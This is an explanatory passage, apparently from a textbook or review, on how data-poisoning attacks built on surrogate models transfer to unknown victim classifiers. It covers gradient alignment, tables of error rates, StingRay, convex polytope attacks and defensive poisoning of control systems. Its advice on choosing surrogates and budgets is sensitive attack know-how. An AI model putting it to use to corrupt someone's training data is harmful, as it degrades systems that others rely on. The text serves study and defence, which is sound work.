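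A *new random seed* changes only the starting weights and other random choices in training. It matters for neural networks, but not for ridge regression, which has one solution for each dataset.

Demontis and colleagues vary the data, the settings and the learner. Muñoz-González and colleagues vary only the learner, because their attacker has the victim's own training set. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues, 2026) first varies the seed and then the learner.

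### Three measures of transfer

Suppose a poisoning point starts at x and the attacker moves it by δ. Let g be the victim's poisoning gradient at x and ĝ the surrogate's. For a short move, the victim's validation loss changes by about δ·g. If the move can be at most ε long, the best choice on the surrogate is to go straight along ĝ, so δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖. The victim's loss then rises by about

ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε S R,

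where S = ‖g‖ is the size of the victim's gradient and

R = (ĝ·g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the victim would move along g and gain ε S. The cosine R, which Demontis and colleagues call *gradient alignment*, is therefore the share of the white-box damage that survives the switch to a surrogate.

Take a surrogate gradient of (3, 4) and a move of length 0.1, which is (0.06, 0.08). Its effect on four different victims would be:

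| Victim's gradient | Size, S | Cosine, R | Rise in loss, white-box | Rise in loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| (12, −5) | 13 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| (5, −12) | 13 | −0.51 | 1.30 | −0.66 |

The second victim is almost perfectly aligned with the surrogate, but hardly any attack can harm it. The last victim is very vulnerable to a white-box attack, but this particular poison improves its performance.

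The third measure is the variability of the surrogate's loss. Demontis and colleagues hold the attack point fixed, train the surrogate on different samples from the same source and compute the variance

V = E[L²] − (E[L])².

If five samples all give a loss of 1, V is 0. If four give 0 and one gives 5, the mean is still 1 but V is 4. An attacker who happened to draw the sample with a loss of 5 would see a peak in the loss that the victim probably doesn't have.

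Sizes and variances can be compared only between models trained with the same learner, whereas the cosine can be compared across different surrogates. An attacker who doesn't know the victim can't compute the size S or the cosine R, because both require the victim's gradient. These measures are therefore more useful for explaining why an attack transferred than for planning one.

Poison built on a surrogate can do more damage than white-box poison. The approximation rules this out, because a cosine never exceeds 1, but the seven-point example from the section on support vector machines shows how it can happen. In that example, a poisoning point that starts at x = 1 has a gradient of zero, so the white-box attack never moves it. Suppose the attacker instead fits the same points by least squares and maximises the squared error on the six clean ones. That loss rises steadily from x = 1 to beyond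 x = 13. If the system accepts inputs up to 10, the point stops at 10, and the support vector machine then classifies every input as negative.

### Eight surrogates and thirteen victims

Demontis and colleagues tested this in the experiment on handwritten 8s and 9s described earlier, where the attacker knew the features but not the training data or the learner. Demontis and colleagues trained two versions of each learner, one weakly and one strongly regularised. For the linear SVM, these used C = 100 (weak) and C = 0.01 (strong).

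The table gives test errors in per cent when poison makes up 20% of the combined training set. Rows are surrogates and columns are victims. The forest has no depth limit, and the network has two hidden layers of 200 neurons and no weight penalty.

| Poison built on | Linear SVM, weak | Linear SVM, strong | Logistic, weak | Logistic, strong | RBF SVM, weak | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
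| No poison | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| The victim itself (white-box) | 34 | 9 | 31 | 28 | 37 | – | – |
| Linear SVM, weak | 29 | 6 | 19 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| Linear SVM, strong | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Logistic, weak | 33 | 7 | 32 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 9 |
| Logistic, strong | 40 | 26 | 37 | 26 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ridge, weak | 35 | 14 | 33 | 20 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Ridge, strong | 41 | 23 | 37 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
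| RBF SVM, weak | 37 | 5 | 29 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 8 |
| RBF SVM, strong | 15 | 11 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Not having the victim's training data made little difference. When the surrogate used the same learner and settings as the victim, the attack raised the victim's error to within five points of the white-box result, and sometimes above it.

Differences in regularisation strength could matter much more. Poison built on the weakly regularised linear SVM raised the error of the strongly regularised one from 4% to only 6%. For logistic regression, poison built on the strongly regularised model did more damage to the weakly regularised one than a white-box attack built on that model itself, but poison built on the weakly regularised model raised the error of the strongly regularised one to only 8%.

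Poison built on logistic regression raised the strongly regularised linear SVM's error to 26%, whereas the white-box attack raised it only to 9%. The white-box search had evidently missed much more damaging poison, perhaps because the SVM's gradient was a poor guide, as in the seven-point example. Strong regularisation (a small C) still helps, since the same logistic-regression poison raised the error of the SVM with the large C to 40%, but it helps much less than it appears to in the white-box comparison.

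For other learners, the benefit of regularisation depended on the amount of poison. Under the white-box attack with 5% poison, logistic regression had an error of 24% with weak regularisation and 9% with strong. At 20% poison, the gap had nearly closed, and both ridge classifiers had an error of 32%. The gap remained large for SVMs with an RBF kernel, at 37% with weak regularisation and 14% with strong.

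The best choice of surrogate also depends on the poisoning budget. In their conference slides, Demontis and colleagues advise matching the victim's complexity, which here means its level of regularisation. Their paper makes an exception for strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates, which generally transfer well to linear victims. Against the weakly regularised linear SVM, the matching surrogate caused more error at a 5% budget, 30% compared with 16% for the strongly regularised logistic surrogate. At a 20% budget, the matching surrogate caused 29% error and the logistic one 40%.

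Poison that ruined linear models often had no effect on the others. Poison made with the strongly regularised logistic surrogate left the neural network at 5% error and a convolutional network at 3%, slightly below the convolutional network's error without poison. Demontis and colleagues suggest that, as explained earlier for neural networks, a flexible model can fit the poison without changing its other predictions. Both random forests, one with a depth limit and one without, stayed at 5% or 6% error throughout. These forests resisted poison designed for smooth learners, but an attack designed for trees might do better.

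The table has no row for random label flips, so some of the damage may come just from adding wrong labels. That can't explain all of it, because the same number of images built on the strongly regularised SVM brought the weakly regularised one to only 10%.

Gradient alignment predicted these results rather poorly. At a 10% budget, the correlation between alignment and the ratio of transferred to white-box error was 0.31, which is statistically significant, but a linear relationship that weak explains only about a tenth of the variation. The corresponding correlation for evading Android malware detectors was 0.69. A poisoning attack usually takes many steps, and the angle between the gradients at the starting point does little to predict where those steps will lead. Low variability of the surrogate's loss helped in evasion but not here, where SVM surrogates with higher variability transferred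 better.

### The same surrogates on faces

Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of six famous people, training classifiers to tell the most photographed one from the other five. They used 300 clean training images instead of 500. These are the errors, in per cent, before and after adding 20% poison built on strongly regularised logistic regression:

| Victim | Digits, before | Digits, after | Faces, before | Faces, after |
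|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak | 4 | 40 | 14 | 46 |
| Linear SVM, strong | 4 | 26 | 17 | 41 |
| RBF SVM, weak | 3 | 4 | 14 | 35 |
| RBF SVM, strong | 3 | 4 | 14 | 39 |
| Random forest | 5 | 5 | 21 | 30 |
| Neural network | 4 | 5 | 16 | 33 |
| Convolutional network | 4 | 3 | 26 | 36 |

The paper says the face results confirm its main findings, but this poison had no effect on the non-linear digit classifiers and seriously damaged the same types of model on faces. The network's error doubled, and the forest's accuracy fell by nine points. For the RBF kernel, the difference may be partly due to a smaller γ, which makes the boundary flatter and closer to a linear model's, but the forest and the network kept the same settings. The face task was also harder before any poisoning and had fewer training images, which could explain the difference, but the experiment didn't vary these factors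 separately.

Although the forest was robust to poison on digits, it was vulnerable to evasion. Small changes to test images, computed on other models, raised the error of forests to around 50%. A pixel that is black in nearly every 9 may give a tree a threshold just above zero, which a barely visible change can cross. A model's resistance to transferred evasion attacks is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to transferred poison.

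### Between linear models and small networks

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested an attacker who knew everything except which learner the victim used. They used the small spam and ransomware tasks described earlier, with 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoning points (about 17% of the combined set), and averaged the results over ten random splits. The learners were logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier trained on squared error) and the network with ten hidden units.

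Poison built on either linear classifier harmed the other almost as much as the one it was built on. It harmed the network less, although the network's error still rose noticeably. Poison built on the network harmed both linear classifiers about equally, but much less than poison built on a linear classifier did.

With back-gradient optimisation, which differentiates through the steps of training, Muñoz-González and colleagues could also use a convolutional network as a surrogate. Ten poisoned digits built on logistic regression had no effect on this network, and ten built on the network affected logistic regression about as much as random label flips did. The attack had barely changed the images, so for a linear model they were little more than ordinary digits with wrong labels. The result on logistic regression is weak evidence about transfer because the poison had hardly harmed the convolutional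 network either.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

All these attackers know the victim's features. In security products that is often unrealistic, as Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, point out. A malware detector may use a published learning method and well-known features, such as the system calls a program makes, together with a secret reputation score and private training data. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse for such a case, so they describe an attacker along four dimensions:

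- **Features:** which features the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** which learner the attacker uses to build the poison.
- **Instances:** which training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

Attackers who lack knowledge about the victim can overestimate how well their poison will work. If the surrogate model has no clean examples in some region, nothing counteracts poison placed there, but the victim may have many clean examples in that region that hold its decision boundary in place.

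The linear approximation can also account for limits on what the attacker can change. Suppose the victim's gradient is (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and the attacker can change only the first two features. The best permitted move is in the direction (3, 4, 0), where the loss rises at a rate of 5 instead of 13. The attacker therefore gets 5/13 of the full effect, or about 38%, even with perfect knowledge of the learner. An attacker who also can't read the third feature would have to build the surrogate without it, which may turn the surrogate's gradient further away from the victim's.

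Suciu and colleagues also designed a targeted attack for such attackers, called StingRay. Its poisoned examples must get their labels from the victim's normal labelling process, resemble existing training examples, barely affect overall performance, and work even when the attacker has tested them only on a surrogate model. Suciu and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on four tasks with three kinds of learner: a convolutional network, a linear SVM and a random forest. Random forests are therefore vulnerable to some poisoning, though changing one prediction is easier than raising the overall error.

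### Thirty surrogates and thirty new networks

In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, the defender does the poisoning. An intruder in an industrial control system can record the signals passing between a controller and a machine, train a network to imitate the machine, and use it to plan tampering that operators won't notice. Fernandes and colleagues imagine a decoy system whose owner slightly alters the signals, so that the intruder learns a wrong model. They tested the idea on ten 60-second recordings of a simulated electric motor that switches on and off.

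The defender trains 30 networks that differ only in their random seed. For each sample j of the motor's output just after a switch, the defender computes how a change in that sample would affect each network's prediction error, and averages the 30 results to get Gⱼ. The change to the sample is then

δⱼ = ε Gⱼ / max |G|.

When the networks disagree on a sample, its change is small because positive and negative values cancel. In some runs, the defender kept only the largest 25% or 50% of the changes.

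This calculation holds the network weights fixed, so Gⱼ is an average of evasion gradients and does not account for how the poison will affect the intruder's training. The study therefore tests whether an easier-to-compute substitute for the poisoning gradient works on models the defender has never seen.

Fernandes and colleagues trained 30 networks with new seeds on each poisoned dataset and tested them on clean signals. Over 12 combinations of size and sparsity, the largest prediction error from poisoning was a median of 2.1 times that from Gaussian noise and 2.4 times that from a random two-level signal, both of the same average strength as the poison. Changing only a quarter of the samples worked nearly as well as changing all of them.

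These averages leave out eight networks with extreme errors, all trained on randomly disturbed data. Excluding them may make the gradient method look better than it was. The new networks also had the same architecture, inputs and training procedure as the defender's. There was no test of poison built on a single network, so we can't tell how much the averaging over 30 contributed.

They then gave the same poisoned data to N4SID, a standard method that fits a linear model of a system and needs no random start. The gradient-based poison caused larger errors than either disturbance in all 12 cases, with median ratios of 9.1 and 8.5. The ratios are higher mainly because random noise hardly affected N4SID, whose errors were generally lower than those of the networks. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the poison repeats nearly the same distortion at every switch, so a linear method may fit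 it as part of the motor's behaviour. This plausibly explains why the poison transfers between very different learners, but the test covers only one simulated motor, which is itself linear.

### Unknown deep networks

Attackers can design targeted attacks on large image networks from the start to transfer between models. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the convex polytope attack mentioned earlier. The attacker sees neither the parameters nor the outputs of the victim's network. The victim takes a network trained on other data and retrains only its last layer, which is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute.

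Because the features of the poisoned images surround those of the target, the target's features are a weighted average of theirs, with weights cᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. The last layer is linear, so the target's score is the same weighted average of the scores:

f(target) = Σᵢ cᵢ f(xᵢ).

If the target also lies among the poisoned images in the victim's feature space, any retrained last layer that gives every poisoned image a positive score will give the target one too.

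If the attacker does not know the victim's network, that network may place the target outside the region spanned by the poisoned images. Suppose there is one feature, with poisoned images at 1 and 9 and the target at 1.5. If the victim's network puts the target at 0.5 instead, a boundary at 0.8 separates it from the poisoned images. A target at 5 would have to move by more than 4 before that could happen. *Bullseye Polytope* (2021) therefore moves the centre of the poisoned images close to the target, and reports a 26.75% improvement in success rate over the best earlier attack.

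The guarantee no longer holds when the victim retrains the whole network, and in the common benchmark described earlier, the convex polytope attack failed completely against networks trained from scratch. Some other poisons survive full retraining. The attack by Engstrom and colleagues kept most of its effect on a more standard network than the one it was built for. This result is better evidence about modern networks than any of the digit tests, although the two networks were closely related.

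### Whether simple surrogates are enough

The systematic comparisons of surrogates and victims for poisoning use very small problems. In their poisoning experiments, Demontis and colleagues use two-class tasks and train on at most 500 clean examples, so each poisoned example carries more weight than it would in a large dataset. The surrogate and victim also use the same features, which makes their gradients more likely to point in similar directions. If a company kept its features private, an attacker would have to guess part of the input.

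There is strong evidence that an attacker targeting linear victims often needs only a simple surrogate. At a 20% budget on digits, poison built on strongly regularised logistic regression did more damage than the white-box attack on four of the six linear victims and came within two points of it on the other two, so keeping the learner secret would not have protected any of them. At a 5% budget, however, the same surrogate caused only about half as much error as the white-box attack on the weakly regularised SVM, so an attacker with little poison gains from knowing the victim's settings.

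The reply is weaker for other victim models, because poison made with the same surrogate doubled a network's error on faces but barely changed a network's error on digits. Demontis and colleagues write that most classifiers can be attacked with almost no knowledge of the model and a small amount of similar data. This claim rests on their evasion experiments, where surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked nearly as well. They did not test smaller surrogate datasets for poisoning.
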